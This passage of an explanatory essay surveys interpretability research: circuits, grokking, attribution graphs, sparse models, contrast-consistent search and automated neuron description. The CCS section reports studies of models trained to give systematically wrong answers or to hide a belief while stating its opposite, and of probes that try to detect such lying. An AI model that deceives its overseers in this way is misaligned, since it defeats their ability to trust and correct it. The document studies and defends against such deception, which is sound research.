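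Studying a head on ordinary text can also change its label. One of the negative name movers, head 7 in layer 10, seems to perform *copy suppression*, lowering the score of a word the model would otherwise copy from earlier in the text. In the dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, one participant calls this the best example of an explanation that holds across all kinds of text. The explanation accounts for 77% of the head's effect on the model's predictions, or 30–40% in a more specific version. Another participant replies that explanations may need to reach about 99%. By the same kind of measure, GPT-2 small already achieves most of GPT-4's performance, so an explanation that recovers 90% of a model's performance could miss everything that makes a stronger model dangerous. The first participant doubts that anyone will reach 99% or needs to.

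### A complete algorithm, and a test on a large model

Researchers have come much closer to a complete explanation for a simpler task, modular addition. Sums wrap around at a fixed number p, just as five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on this task and worked out the entire algorithm. The network turns each number into an angle, adds the angles, and reads off the answer.

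It represents the inputs a and b as sines and cosines at a few frequencies k. It then combines them using identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) gives the resulting score for each candidate answer c as

Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

Every term in the sum reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. With a single frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high, but adding several frequencies makes the right one stand out. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the original networks used between three and eight frequencies.

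Nanda and colleagues confirmed the algorithm by examining the weights and activations and by removing individual frequencies. Their analysis also helped explain *grokking*, in which a network memorizes its training examples and then, much later, suddenly begins to get new ones right. They found that before this sudden improvement, the network gradually builds the general algorithm while still relying on memorized answers. It removes those answers once the algorithm is in place.

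Even here, the explanation applies only to the networks that people examined. Other training settings can produce a different algorithm, nicknamed the "pizza", instead of the original "clock". The two are easy to confuse, because *Grokking Can Be Steered* reports that the mathematical description suited to either one explains 81% of the variance in an artificial example of the other. Only a test designed to separate them can show which one a network uses. Reverse-engineering by hand can also stall because nobody has had the right idea yet. Modular multiplication looked disordered for years, until *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) analysed it with a different mathematical transform and found that the network converts it into addition.

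*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), the Chinchilla study that Hendrycks cites against the circuit programme, was an early test on a large model. Researchers at Google DeepMind asked how the model gets from knowing the right answer to a multiple-choice question to giving its letter. Activation patching and the other standard tools worked at this scale without much trouble, and led to a small set of heads and MLPs. Some of the heads seemed to track an item's place in a list, such as "the second option", but this explained their behaviour only partly when the researchers replaced the usual letters with random ones.

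### Attribution graphs

In 2025 Anthropic introduced a method that starts from one prompt and builds the circuit from features, which are usually easier to label than heads or neurons. The researchers first train a *replacement model*, in which a network called a cross-layer transcoder replaces the MLPs. Like a sparse autoencoder, the transcoder has a dictionary of features, but each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the output of that layer and later ones.

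The replacement is imperfect, so for each prompt the researchers add error terms that make up the difference from the real model. They also copy the real model's attention patterns and hold them fixed. They can then calculate how much each active feature contributes to every later feature and to the output. These contributions are the edges of an *attribution graph*, whose nodes are the features, input tokens and errors.

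A standard example is the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which a model should complete with "Austin". Even after the weakest nodes are removed, the graph for a short prompt like this can contain several thousand features. A person works back from "Austin", reads the texts that most strongly activate each important feature, and groups features that seem to do the same job. One group might stand for Texas and another for naming a capital. The finished diagram shows "Dallas" leading to "Texas", which combines with "capital" to give "Austin".

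By one estimate, all this takes an experienced person about two hours per prompt. Anthropic's researchers said the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. These figures suggest roughly a working day for each useful graph, although people may give up early on hopeless prompts. Researchers have since automated parts of the tracing and grouping.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, note that the graphs don't fully explain why heads attend where they do. This is a serious gap because so much of the IOI circuit depends on attention. They also note that the general connections between features are noisy, so researchers have to make a new graph for each prompt. A circuit built from substitute parts may also partly reflect which substitutes the researchers chose.

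### Training models to have simple circuits

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI train models that are easier to reverse-engineer, so they don't need substitute parts. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They keep fewer weights as training goes on, until the sparsest models have about one nonzero weight in 1,000. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes the model less able to spread a concept across many neurons.

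The researchers trained these models on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest set of nodes that could still perform the task with all other nodes frozen at their average values. A node here is a single neuron or channel, much smaller than an attention head. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict text equally well. When the researchers disabled only the nodes in a circuit, performance on its task collapsed.

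Gao and colleagues interpreted three circuits by hand, spending about a researcher-day on each. One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 connections, selects a single or double quotation mark to close a piece of quoted text. In an early layer, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text.

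Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, and the researchers haven't managed to keep circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect sparse models to reach the frontier. To partly overcome these limits, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with layers that translate between the two. Changing "double quote" to "single quote" inside the sparse model and translating that change into the ordinary model made the ordinary model much more likely to output a single quote. These results are preliminary and cover only two tasks.

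A researcher in Anthropic's fellows programme repeated the main experiment on models trained on simple English stories. The sparse models again tended to have smaller circuits, and the circuits looked readable. But several results suggest the search can produce circuits the model doesn't really use.

In one test, the researcher searched for a circuit that performs a nonsense task, following male names with "is" and female names with "when". The search found one with about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate. The sensible version of the task, choosing between "he" and "she", needed about 10 nodes. In other cases, a node responded to one thing in the full model and to something different in the circuit.

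The most worrying result came from a test in which the model had to choose the pronoun that matches the first of two names in a sentence. The circuit search used only sentences with one male and one female name, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that doesn't match the second name. On new sentences with two names of the same gender, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%. Many of the circuits gave it a probability near zero, so they must have been relying on the second name.

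The replication mostly set disabled nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues used averages. The researcher thinks averages might have given more faithful circuits, and attributes the problem to the search procedure rather than to sparse training. Someone working on a related method replied that they had seen similar problems with it. A search that can disable many nodes at once can choose nodes whose effects cancel out to give the right answer. The commenter suggested disabling random or deliberately difficult subsets of nodes instead, so that a circuit has to work whichever ones are missing. Gao and colleagues had also written that using averages is an imperfect test, and that full confidence would need some form of causal scrubbing. Until someone applies a stricter test, a small and readable circuit is best treated as a hypothesis.

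### Predicting what a change will do

A description of a neuron can tell people when it will fire. With a good circuit they can also work out what the model will do if they change one of its parts. Wang and colleagues did this for the S-inhibition heads, which carry two signals: which name appeared twice, and where it first appeared. They replaced these heads' outputs with ones from altered sentences, so that either signal could be intact or reversed, and the name signal could also be random. The logit difference came out close to

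2.31 × position + 0.99 × name,

where an intact signal counts as 1, a reversed one as −1 and a random one as 0. With both reversed, the formula gives −3.30 and the measured value was −3.16, so the model preferred "John" about as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". The researchers fitted the formula to the same six results it describes, which makes it weaker evidence than a forecast. It does show that the two signals roughly add up, and that position matters more.

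"Interpretability in the Wild" also used the circuit to look for sentences that would confuse the model. If the model depends on spotting repeated names, repeating "Mary" should cause errors, and the error rate did rise from 0.7% to 23%. Repeating "John" once more had no such effect. The paper acknowledges, however, that anyone could have thought of this trick without a circuit.

He and colleagues have made such claims more rigorous. They recorded 223 claims about circuits in seven language models, for example about the smallest number of heads that carry a recalled fact, and predicted how many interventions it would take to confirm each one. They confirmed 220, about nine in ten within the predicted range. However, the claims were about which heads matter, not about the algorithm the heads carry out.

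The best example of a forecast comes from Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse models, in which one circuit decides whether to close a Python list with one bracket or two. An attention head averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far, and a later head outputs two brackets if the average is high enough. The researchers correctly predicted that a very long nested list would dilute the average and make the model close it with only one bracket. The same method worked on ordinary models of similar ability. "Depth of list nesting" would be a fair description of the channel that holds the average, but nobody could have predicted the failure from that description because it doesn't mention the averaging.

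## Contrast-consistent search: finding truth without labels

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) trains a probe on a subject model's activations to answer yes-or-no questions, without giving it the right answers. It doesn't produce descriptions or trace circuits. Burns, Ye and colleagues at Berkeley, including Steinhardt, introduced the method in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). It was an early attempt at the strategy Steinhardt now favours, learning about a model by optimizing an automatic objective on plenty of data. Because CCS is so small, critics could work out exactly what its objective rewards, which is much harder for a large model trained to write descriptions.

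A language model can produce false output even when it has the information to do better. A model trained to imitate people may repeat their misconceptions, and one trained to please human raters may learn to make errors that the raters miss. An ordinary probe could be used to detect truth in the activations, but training it requires correct answers. Burns and colleagues wanted a method that would still work on questions nobody can answer.

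### How the search works

The researchers write out a question, such as "Are cats mammals?", twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". These two texts, x⁺ and x⁻, are a *contrast pair*, and exactly one of them is true. The researchers run both through the subject model and save the activation at the last token of each.

The two activations differ partly because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", which has nothing to do with cats. To remove this difference, the researchers subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text's activation, and do the same for the "No" texts. They hope that after this *normalization*, the main difference left within each pair is that one text is true and the other false.

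The probe turns a normalized activation φ(x) into a probability that the text is true:

p(x) = σ(θ·φ(x) + b).

Here θ is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts θ and b to make this loss as small as possible, averaged over all the pairs:

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))².

The left-hand term is small when the two probabilities add up to about 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could achieve that by outputting 0.5 for every statement, so the right-hand term rewards confidence by being small only when at least one probability is close to 0.

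Suppose the probe assigns "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and "No" a probability of 0.2. The loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² + 0.2² = 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Assigning 0.5 to both would give a loss of 0.25. The probe's final score for "Yes" is the average of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.85, so it classifies cats as mammals.

But a probe that gave "Yes" 0.2 and "No" 0.9 would also have a loss of 0.05, and it would answer that they aren't. The loss can sort statements into two groups but can't determine which group is the true one. Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment scored better on the test questions, so their method relied on a little information from the right answers. They also suggested a way to avoid this. If two statements fall into opposite groups, the claim that both are true must be false, so the group containing that claim is the false one. Bashkansky (2023), in *Surely You're Lying, Mr.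 Model*, later used this kind of logic to make CCS fully unsupervised.

### The original results

The researchers tested CCS on six models, including T5 and GPT-J, and on ten datasets, from film reviews to common-sense questions. They left one model, T0, out of the averages because it had been trained on nine of the ten datasets. Across the other five, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers, given without examples to learn from and corrected for bias towards one answer, were right 67.2% of the time. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%, so CCS closed about a quarter of the gap between the models' own answers and the labelled probe. CCS was also about half as sensitive to the wording of the prompt as the models' own answers were.

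The researchers cared more about whether CCS kept working when the model's output was wrong than about beating the model's own answers. To test this, they put absurd answers in front of the questions, such as one placing the 1992 Olympics on the moon. The accuracy of UnifiedQA, a model trained to answer questions, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

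This evidence is weaker than it looks because it comes from one model out of six. The prefix did little harm to the other models' answers. Correct answers in the prefix had a similar effect, and Burns and colleagues acknowledged that UnifiedQA may have been reacting to unusual text rather than imitating falsehoods. Stronger prompts also hurt CCS. When later testers put the wrong answer before the question, accuracy on DeBERTa fell below 31% for every method they tried.

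Another experiment is better evidence that CCS finds information missing from the model's output. The researchers took a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in missing words, and placed "positive" or "negative" in the middle of a prompt about a product review. The model's output at the end of the prompt identified the right label 71.6% of the time, while CCS reached 93.7% using the activations at the same point. The probes also worked across tasks. One trained only on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% across the datasets, about as accurate as probes trained separately on each.

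Burns and colleagues didn't test models that actively lie, because they knew of no suitable test.

### Why Burns expected it to scale

Collin Burns, the lead author, hoped that a refined version of CCS could eventually recover what a superhuman model believes. People can't give feedback on questions that are too hard for them. A method without labels applies the same procedure to hard and easy questions, so Burns thought its success on questions people can check would be some evidence of how well it works on the rest.

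Burns also had reasons to expect that models represent truth in a way the method could find. A text that has been accurate so far will probably stay accurate, so tracking truth helps a model predict text. Models often represent useful properties, such as whether a review is positive, as simple directions in activation space. Truth also obeys logical rules that he expected few other features to obey.

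The most serious difficulty, which Burns foresaw, is that a model that predicts human writing will probably also represent what a person would say is true, and that feature satisfies the same consistency rules. He guessed that a model would consistently represent only a few such truth-like features, so researchers could list them and choose the right one with perhaps one to three more bits of information. For example, on a question too hard for any person, the "what a human would say" feature should be near 50/50, while the model's own belief should be confident.

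Burns estimated a probability of about 75–80% that future models would fit this picture or that developers could easily adjust them to fit it. One commenter was somewhat less confident and put less weight than Burns on the absence of labels. The commenter reasoned that an ordinary probe trained with labels should also find truth if the model represents it simply enough, and that both methods are likely to fail if it doesn't.

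### Any yes-or-no feature will do

Burns's plan depends on truth being one of only a few things that satisfy the loss. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) give a short proof that the loss itself does not guarantee this.

Let h be any yes-or-no feature of a question q, with h(q) equal to 1 or 0. It could be whether the question has an even number of letters. Now consider a probe that outputs

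p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q).

The consistency term is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0. The confidence term is min(h, 1 − h)², which is also 0 because either h or 1 − h is 0. The total loss is therefore zero, its minimum. The probe's final answer is the average of h and 1 − (1 − h), which is h. So a probe that answers "Are cats mammals?" by counting letters can minimize the CCS loss.

The researchers also proved a version for probes that are less than certain, using a corrected loss that counts a probability near 1 as confident too. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, this loss is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. Replacing each probability with one minus itself gives 0.1 and 0.8, which changes the answer from yes to no but leaves the loss at 0.02. The same replacement can be made for any set of questions, so for every probe that CCS might find and any chosen pattern of answers, some probe gives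 that pattern with exactly the same loss.

The proof shows only that such probes exist as mathematical functions. A linear probe can use only information that the activations represent linearly, which may not include the number of letters in a question. Real probes also can't output exactly 0 or 1. CCS could therefore still find truth in practice, but the loss can't be the reason. Success would have to depend on which features training picks up most easily, and nothing ensures that truth is among them.

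### Bananas, sheds and Alice

The DeepMind team tested which features CCS picks up by adding known features to the prompts. In the simplest experiment, they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. They ran these prompts through Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model from the multiple-choice circuit study, and trained CCS probes from 50 random starting points. CCS could usually tell positive reviews from negative ones without the extra words, but when they were added, its accuracy on the reviews was no better than chance, and many of the probes learned to separate "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

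Real datasets don't end in words like "Banana", so the researchers next used a character's opinion. They described Alice as an expert on film reviews and gave her a randomly chosen opinion, positive or negative, of each one. The probes then mostly predicted Alice's opinion. Probes on a version of T5 trained to follow instructions were less affected, but they also picked up her opinion when the prompt repeated it five times. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes may have detected whether the label at the end matched the one in the sentence about Alice, rather than her opinion as such.

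That explanation doesn't work for the subtlest experiment, because Alice never states an opinion on the question being asked. The prompt shows her sorting texts by topic. She mislabels only the texts about companies, because she dislikes capitalism and avoids the word "company". Nearly half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla then gave the wrong answer on new texts about companies, as Alice would have, but still did well on other topics. The other probes, which differed only in their random starting points, mostly answered correctly. Simpler methods without labels stayed accurate here, and so did CCS on the instruction-trained T5.

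A probe trained with labels worked well throughout these experiments. The truth was still in the activations, and CCS had found something more prominent. It is a cheap method that scales easily because nobody has to label anything, but the wrong thing can satisfy a cheap objective that scales. (Objectives that reward a describer for text from which another model can rebuild an activation raise the same worry.)

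More consistency rules might exclude features that track an irrelevant word like "banana", but they would have trouble excluding a feature that represents Alice's beliefs. Her beliefs can be as consistent as anyone's, so that feature will pass the same logical tests as the model's own knowledge. Burns argued that there should be few such features. Farquhar and colleagues expect many, because knowing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps predict internet text. This is their main disagreement, and neither side has counted such features in a large model. The DeepMind team was more than 95% confident that CCS itself wouldn't directly help with alignment, and about 70% confident that unsupervised consistency methods in general wouldn't either.

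### Most of the work is in the contrast pairs

The loss contributes little to the accuracy of CCS. In the original experiments, Burns and colleagues also applied a much older method, principal component analysis (PCA), to the difference between the two activations in each pair, as a comparison. PCA finds the direction along which data vary most, and it was roughly 97–98% as accurate as CCS. Farquhar and colleagues credit Scott Emmons with noticing this in the reported results.

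A short calculation explains why this works. Let X be the score of a "Yes" text along some direction and Y the score of the matching "No" text. Normalization makes both average zero, so the variance of their difference is

E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY].

The two squared terms are large when scores are far from zero, which resembles confidence. The remaining term adds to the total when X and Y have opposite signs, which resembles consistency. The contrast pairs therefore build consistency into PCA, so Farquhar and colleagues aren't quite right to describe PCA as ignoring it entirely. But the calculation supports their broader conclusion. If CCS behaves much like a search for the direction of greatest variation, it will find whatever varies most within the pairs, whether or not that is truth.

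Fry, Fallows and colleagues designed a different loss in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*. At one setting it yields almost the same probe as the original loss, and at another it may yield a more accurate one.

Fabien Roger's *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (2023) gives some evidence in favour of CCS. A single probe trained on all the datasets a model could solve did about as well as a separate probe for each, so CCS isn't just learning something different for each dataset. But on some easy datasets, probes with random weights already averaged 75% when Roger chose which group to call true in the same way as for CCS. Burns replied, fairly, that going from 75% to 95%, as CCS did in that setting, removes four-fifths of the errors. Still, 75% is a better baseline than the 50% people had assumed.

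Roger then trained 20 probes in sequence, requiring each probe's direction to be at right angles to all the earlier ones. Average accuracy fell only slightly. On UnifiedQA, for example, removing the direction that CCS had found lowered its accuracy from 92% to 91%. He concluded that there are many truth-like directions and that choosing the right one might be hard.

Burns suspected that the 20 probes were all detecting the same distinction between true and false statements in slightly different ways. One of Roger's own experiments supports this. When he removed a single direction, the difference between the average activations for true and false statements, the accuracy of every linear probe fell to chance. There may effectively be only one truth-like feature on these datasets. The experiment doesn't show whether that feature represents the model's beliefs or a typical person's, because the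 two would agree on nearly all of the questions.

Roger also found that CCS often fails at its own objective on new questions. A probe that outputs 0.4 for every input has a loss of 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.2, and the trained probes sometimes had a higher loss. A probe could assign high probabilities to both "Yes" and "No" and still give the right final answer, because averaging hides the contradiction. On GPT-J, the model in the original tests most like today's chatbots, adding "That's right!" to the end of the text made the probe much less accurate at the last layer. Probes eight layers earlier were less affected.

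The original experiments had another hidden advantage because every dataset contained equal numbers of each answer. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* shows that CCS can fail without this balance. Balancing a dataset requires knowing the answers, so nobody could do it for questions that humans can't answer.

### Models trained to give wrong answers

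Burns had wanted a test in which models give false answers despite internally representing the truth. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built one in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* by training models to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and to make a systematic error when it contains "Bob". In the addition task, for example, a model prompted with "Bob" accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. Because the errors follow a rule, a probe can't succeed just by reversing every answer.

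The hardest test used difficult questions under Bob's name. The researchers took the gap between a probe trained to reproduce Bob's answers and one trained on the truth under Alice's name, and measured how much of it each probe closed.

| Method, all on contrast pairs | Trained on | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, a standard probe with labels | Alice's easy questions | 75% |
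| CCS | Alice's easy questions | 54% |
| PCA | Alice's easy questions | 54% |
| PCA | All questions, Alice's and Bob's | 36% |
| CCS | All questions, Alice's and Bob's | 15% |

The top row is encouraging for probes in general. Even when a model gives Bob's wrong answer, its middle layers hold much of the information about the right one, and a probe trained only on honest, easy cases can read it. CCS also recovers a good deal when trained on those same trusted cases. It does worst when trained on all the cases, which is how Burns and colleagues meant it to be used. Bob's errors then give it another consistent pattern to find. Having trusted examples may therefore matter more than doing without labels, but people lack such examples for superhuman models.

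Labels don't solve the problem by themselves either. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained probes on LLaMA 30b, an open model from Meta, using labeled statements about animals, cities, inventions and other subjects. They then tested the probes on scientific facts. The probes were right about 82% of the time on sentences such as "The earth orbits the sun". On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to around 40%, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated versions only to between 53% and 60%.

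The probes had evidently learned something that correlates with truth in simple sentences but not in sentences containing the word "not". CCS also failed to generalize in basic ways in Levinstein and Herrmann's tests. They conclude that even if language models have beliefs, neither kind of probe is likely to find them reliably.

### Repairs and successors

Some researchers have tried to fix CCS while keeping its basic idea. Ordinary normalization removes the difference between "Yes" and "No", which leaves the next most prominent feature for the probe to find. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) extends that step by normalizing within clusters of similar activations. If all the "Banana" prompts fall into one cluster and the "Shed" prompts into another, normalizing each cluster should remove the difference between "Banana" and "Shed". The method helps only with distracting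 features that form their own clusters.

Schouten and Bloem (2025) rewrote the search as an eigenproblem, a standard matrix calculation with an exact solution. Their versions perform about as well as CCS and remove the dependence on random starting points that made half of the probes match Alice's opinion. The method still searches for consistency, so the problem of telling truth from other consistent features remains. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal have adapted CCS to test whether a model's representations of harmful and safe statements stay consistent when the statements are reversed.

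Burns later co-authored *Unsupervised Elicitation* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025), which describes a method that doesn't use a probe. Its algorithm searches for labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another, then trains the model on them. In tests covering common misconceptions, the correctness of math solutions and helpfulness, the method did about as well as training on human labels. The researchers also used it to train a chat assistant from the base model of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, and this assistant beat one trained in a similar way with human supervision.

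These results are much stronger than those of CCS, and they show that consistency can be a useful training signal. But the method makes a model better at a task without revealing what the model represented as true beforehand. Labels that are easy to predict from one another could also come from any concept the model represents well, including what most people think, and agreement with human labels can't rule that out.

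Probes still have Alice's problem in recent tests. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three language models play characters whose beliefs contradict reality, such as a conspiracy theorist, and collected 8,916 answers, which people reviewed. They ran eight existing lie-detection probes on these answers to test whether the probes' outputs matched the facts or the character's beliefs. Many probes failed, especially when the true and false answers came from the same character. The researchers think probes need training data in which truth isn't correlated with other properties. Creating such data would again require people to know the truth.

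Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four lie detectors on 31 open-weight models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters. When a prompt told the models to lie or gave them a motive to, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. Cooney then tested the detectors on 13 models trained to hold a hidden belief and say the opposite. The two activation probes and a detector based on the model's output probabilities became much less accurate. The fourth detector, a language model that read the written reasoning, still did well, with an accuracy of 0.82 when true and false statements counted equally. It had an advantage, because Cooney had used that same reasoning to verify what the models believed.

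## Automatic descriptions of single neurons and features

In automatic description, researchers pick a *unit*, meaning a single neuron or SAE feature, and have a language model work out what it responds to. A probe, by contrast, finds only what its builders thought to look for. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the procedure that most later work builds on. It uses three models: the subject model, a describer, and a *simulator*, which tries to predict the unit's activations from the description alone. If the simulator succeeds, the description has captured something about when the unit fires.

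### One neuron, from excerpts to label

Transluce's version of the procedure is the easiest to follow because the lab published its intermediate steps. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) described every neuron in the chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, including neuron 8883 in layer 31.

The researchers first ran the model on a large collection of chatbot conversations and web pages, and kept the excerpts where each neuron's activation was highest. For neuron 8883, these included a notice to shareholders in capital letters, a Russian sentence about data sets, a software bug report and an Italian sentence about black holes. Neurons in this model can also have large negative activations, so the researchers kept the excerpts with the lowest activations too and gave each neuron two descriptions. The two descriptions are sometimes related. For example, one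 neuron is strongly negative on text about the Pacific Northwest and strongly positive on phrases like "east coast".

A describer then read 10 to 20 of the excerpts, with the most active tokens highlighted, and proposed a description. It repeated this many times with different selections of excerpts. One proposal for neuron 8883 was "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation", which is broad enough to fit many kinds of text. Another was a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB". This is a much better answer because the fragments appear in "ABLE" in the shareholder notice, in "NOTABUG" in the bug report, in the Italian "stabilito" and, in Cyrillic letters, in the Russian word for "sets".

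To choose between the proposals automatically, Choi and colleagues used a simulator that read each one alongside excerpts the describer had not seen, and predicted the neuron's activation at every token on a scale from 0 to 10. They then scored each proposal by comparing these predictions with the real activations, where 1 is a perfect score. The proposal about technical terms scored 0.01, and the one about word fragments scored 0.86. Prompting a large model to simulate every proposal would have been too slow, so they trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to do it.

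In the last step, the researchers kept the best of 50 proposals for each of 2,000 neurons and trained the describer to produce those proposals directly. With 50 attempts per neuron, the trained describer reached a quality that would have taken the untrained one about 150.

### What the score rewards

The simulator score is a Pearson correlation. For real activations aᵢ with average ā, and predictions pᵢ with average p̄, it is

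r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(pᵢ − p̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²].

Suppose the real activations on five tokens are 0, 8, 1, 0 and 6, and the simulator predicts 1, 7, 0, 0 and 8. The averages are 3 and 3.2. Subtracting each average from its own set of values gives −3, 5, −2, −3 and 3 for the real activations and −2.2, 3.8, −3.2, −3.2 and 4.8 for the predictions. The products of the matching pairs add up to 56. The squares add up to 56 for the real activations and 62.8 for the predictions. The score is therefore 56/√(56 × 62.8), or about 0.94.

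Now suppose another description leads the simulator to predict 4, 7, 5, 4 and 6. According to these predictions, the unit fires on every token, although it was silent on two and almost silent on a third. The score is 19/√(56 × 6.8), or about 0.97, higher than before. Subtracting the averages removes any error in the overall level, and dividing by the spread removes any error in scale, so the score measures only whether the predictions rise and fall in the right places.

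A second weakness is the choice of test excerpts. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". If the describer misses this condition and writes only "the word 'stop'", the simulator will predict activity at every "stop". The mistake barely lowers the score if the test text rarely contains the word in other contexts. Choi and colleagues scored each description on 25 excerpts, 20 with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. The random excerpts lower the score of a description that fits everything, but five are unlikely to include "stop" in another context, such as "stop sign".

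The OpenAI team also had a stricter measure, which Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain in their course notes, *Automated Interpretability*. It works like Gao's test of full understanding, but on one neuron at a time. Simulated activations replace the real ones, and the score depends on how much the model's output changes. A description scores 1 if the output stays the same and 0 if the simulated values do no better than the neuron's average activation. This measure takes a lot of computing power, and the team found that it agreed reasonably well with the correlation, so they mostly used the correlation.

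A description might also help the simulator in a way no person would understand. To test for this, the team asked people to judge the descriptions, and the judges preferred the ones with higher scores.

### From GPT-2 to Llama

The first results were poor. The OpenAI team had GPT-4 describe all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. For each neuron, GPT-4 used the 20 excerpts, out of 50,000, that activated it most strongly. The average score was 0.151. OpenAI reported that just over 1,000 neurons, about a third of one percent, had descriptions scoring at least 0.8, and that most of these neurons weren't very interesting. People wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 did.

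The trends were more discouraging than the average score. Scores rose slowly with the size of the describer but fell sharply with the size of the subject model, so using larger models for both might not have improved them. Deeper layers also scored worse.

One experiment suggested that neurons might be the wrong thing to describe. The researchers started with random directions in activation space, had GPT-4 describe each one, adjusted the direction to fit its description better, then repeated the process. Atkinson and Feucht report that the resulting directions in layer 10 scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. This shows that describable directions exist, but not that GPT-2 uses them, because the procedure selects directions for being easy to describe.

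A year and a half later, Transluce's descriptions of Llama's 458,752 neurons scored much higher, averaging 0.61 on a sample of 100 neurons. Some of the improvement is real, but the subject model and the texts were different, and Transluce used a simulator trained for the task, which gives higher scores than one that only follows a prompt. When Choi and colleagues rescored the same descriptions with a prompted simulator, more like OpenAI's, the average was 0.38. Even a description that scores 0.61 accounts for only about 37% of the variation in the test activations (0.61 squared).

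To compare the describer with people, one of the researchers described the same 100 neurons by hand. This researcher had written the best descriptions of four experts in a trial round, and could check drafts against the simulator and revise them. The hand-written descriptions averaged 0.55, and the automatic ones scored higher on 75 of the 100 neurons. Under the prompted simulator, which had not been trained on similar machine-written descriptions, the averages were 0.38 and 0.34, and the automatic ones scored higher on 65. The researcher submitted about three drafts per neuron, while the describer had 25 attempts. The describer seems about as good as one careful expert, and perhaps slightly better at writing descriptions that score well with a simulator.

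Automated description is clearly cheaper than expert description. The expert needed 3.6 minutes per neuron, and at that rate, writing two descriptions for every neuron in the model would take more than 27 years of full-time work. Transluce's pipeline did it for about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron.

Choi and colleagues also trained an even cheaper describer, based on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model whose neurons it describes. They report that it scored slightly higher than the describer used to train it, which was a trained version of GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini is a cheaper relative of GPT-4, although Steinhardt has presented this work as a small model beating GPT-4.

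More computing power produced better descriptions, as Steinhardt's argument requires. As the number of attempts per neuron grew, the average score of the best attempt followed a smooth curve that flattened towards a ceiling. The researchers could use the first 25 attempts to predict the results up to 50. Training the describer on the best attempts raised the ceiling, though the second round of training helped much less than the first. Asking the describer to reason step by step lowered the scores, probably because its proposals became less varied.

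### Cheaper scores for millions of features

SAEs make the problem of scale worse, since one subject model can have millions of features. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) presents EleutherAI's pipeline for describing features at this scale. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model reads 40 short excerpts for each feature and writes a description, at a cost of about $200 per million features. Scoring the descriptions costs far more. Running a simulator on 100,000 features costs $3,600 with an efficient method and $18,700 without it.

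The researchers therefore stopped requiring descriptions to predict how strongly a feature fires at every token. An SAE feature is inactive nearly all the time, so it mostly matters whether it fires at all. They gave a scoring model simpler tasks and compared its scores with people's ratings of 81 descriptions.

| Score | What the scoring model does | Cost per 100,000 features | Correlation with human ratings |
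|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicts the activation at every token | $3,600 or more | 0.60 |
| Fuzzing | Judges whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature | $676 | 0.69 |
| Detection | Judges whether a passage activates the feature | $588 | 0.59 |
| Surprisal | Predicts the passage's text with and without the description | Not reported | 0.34 |
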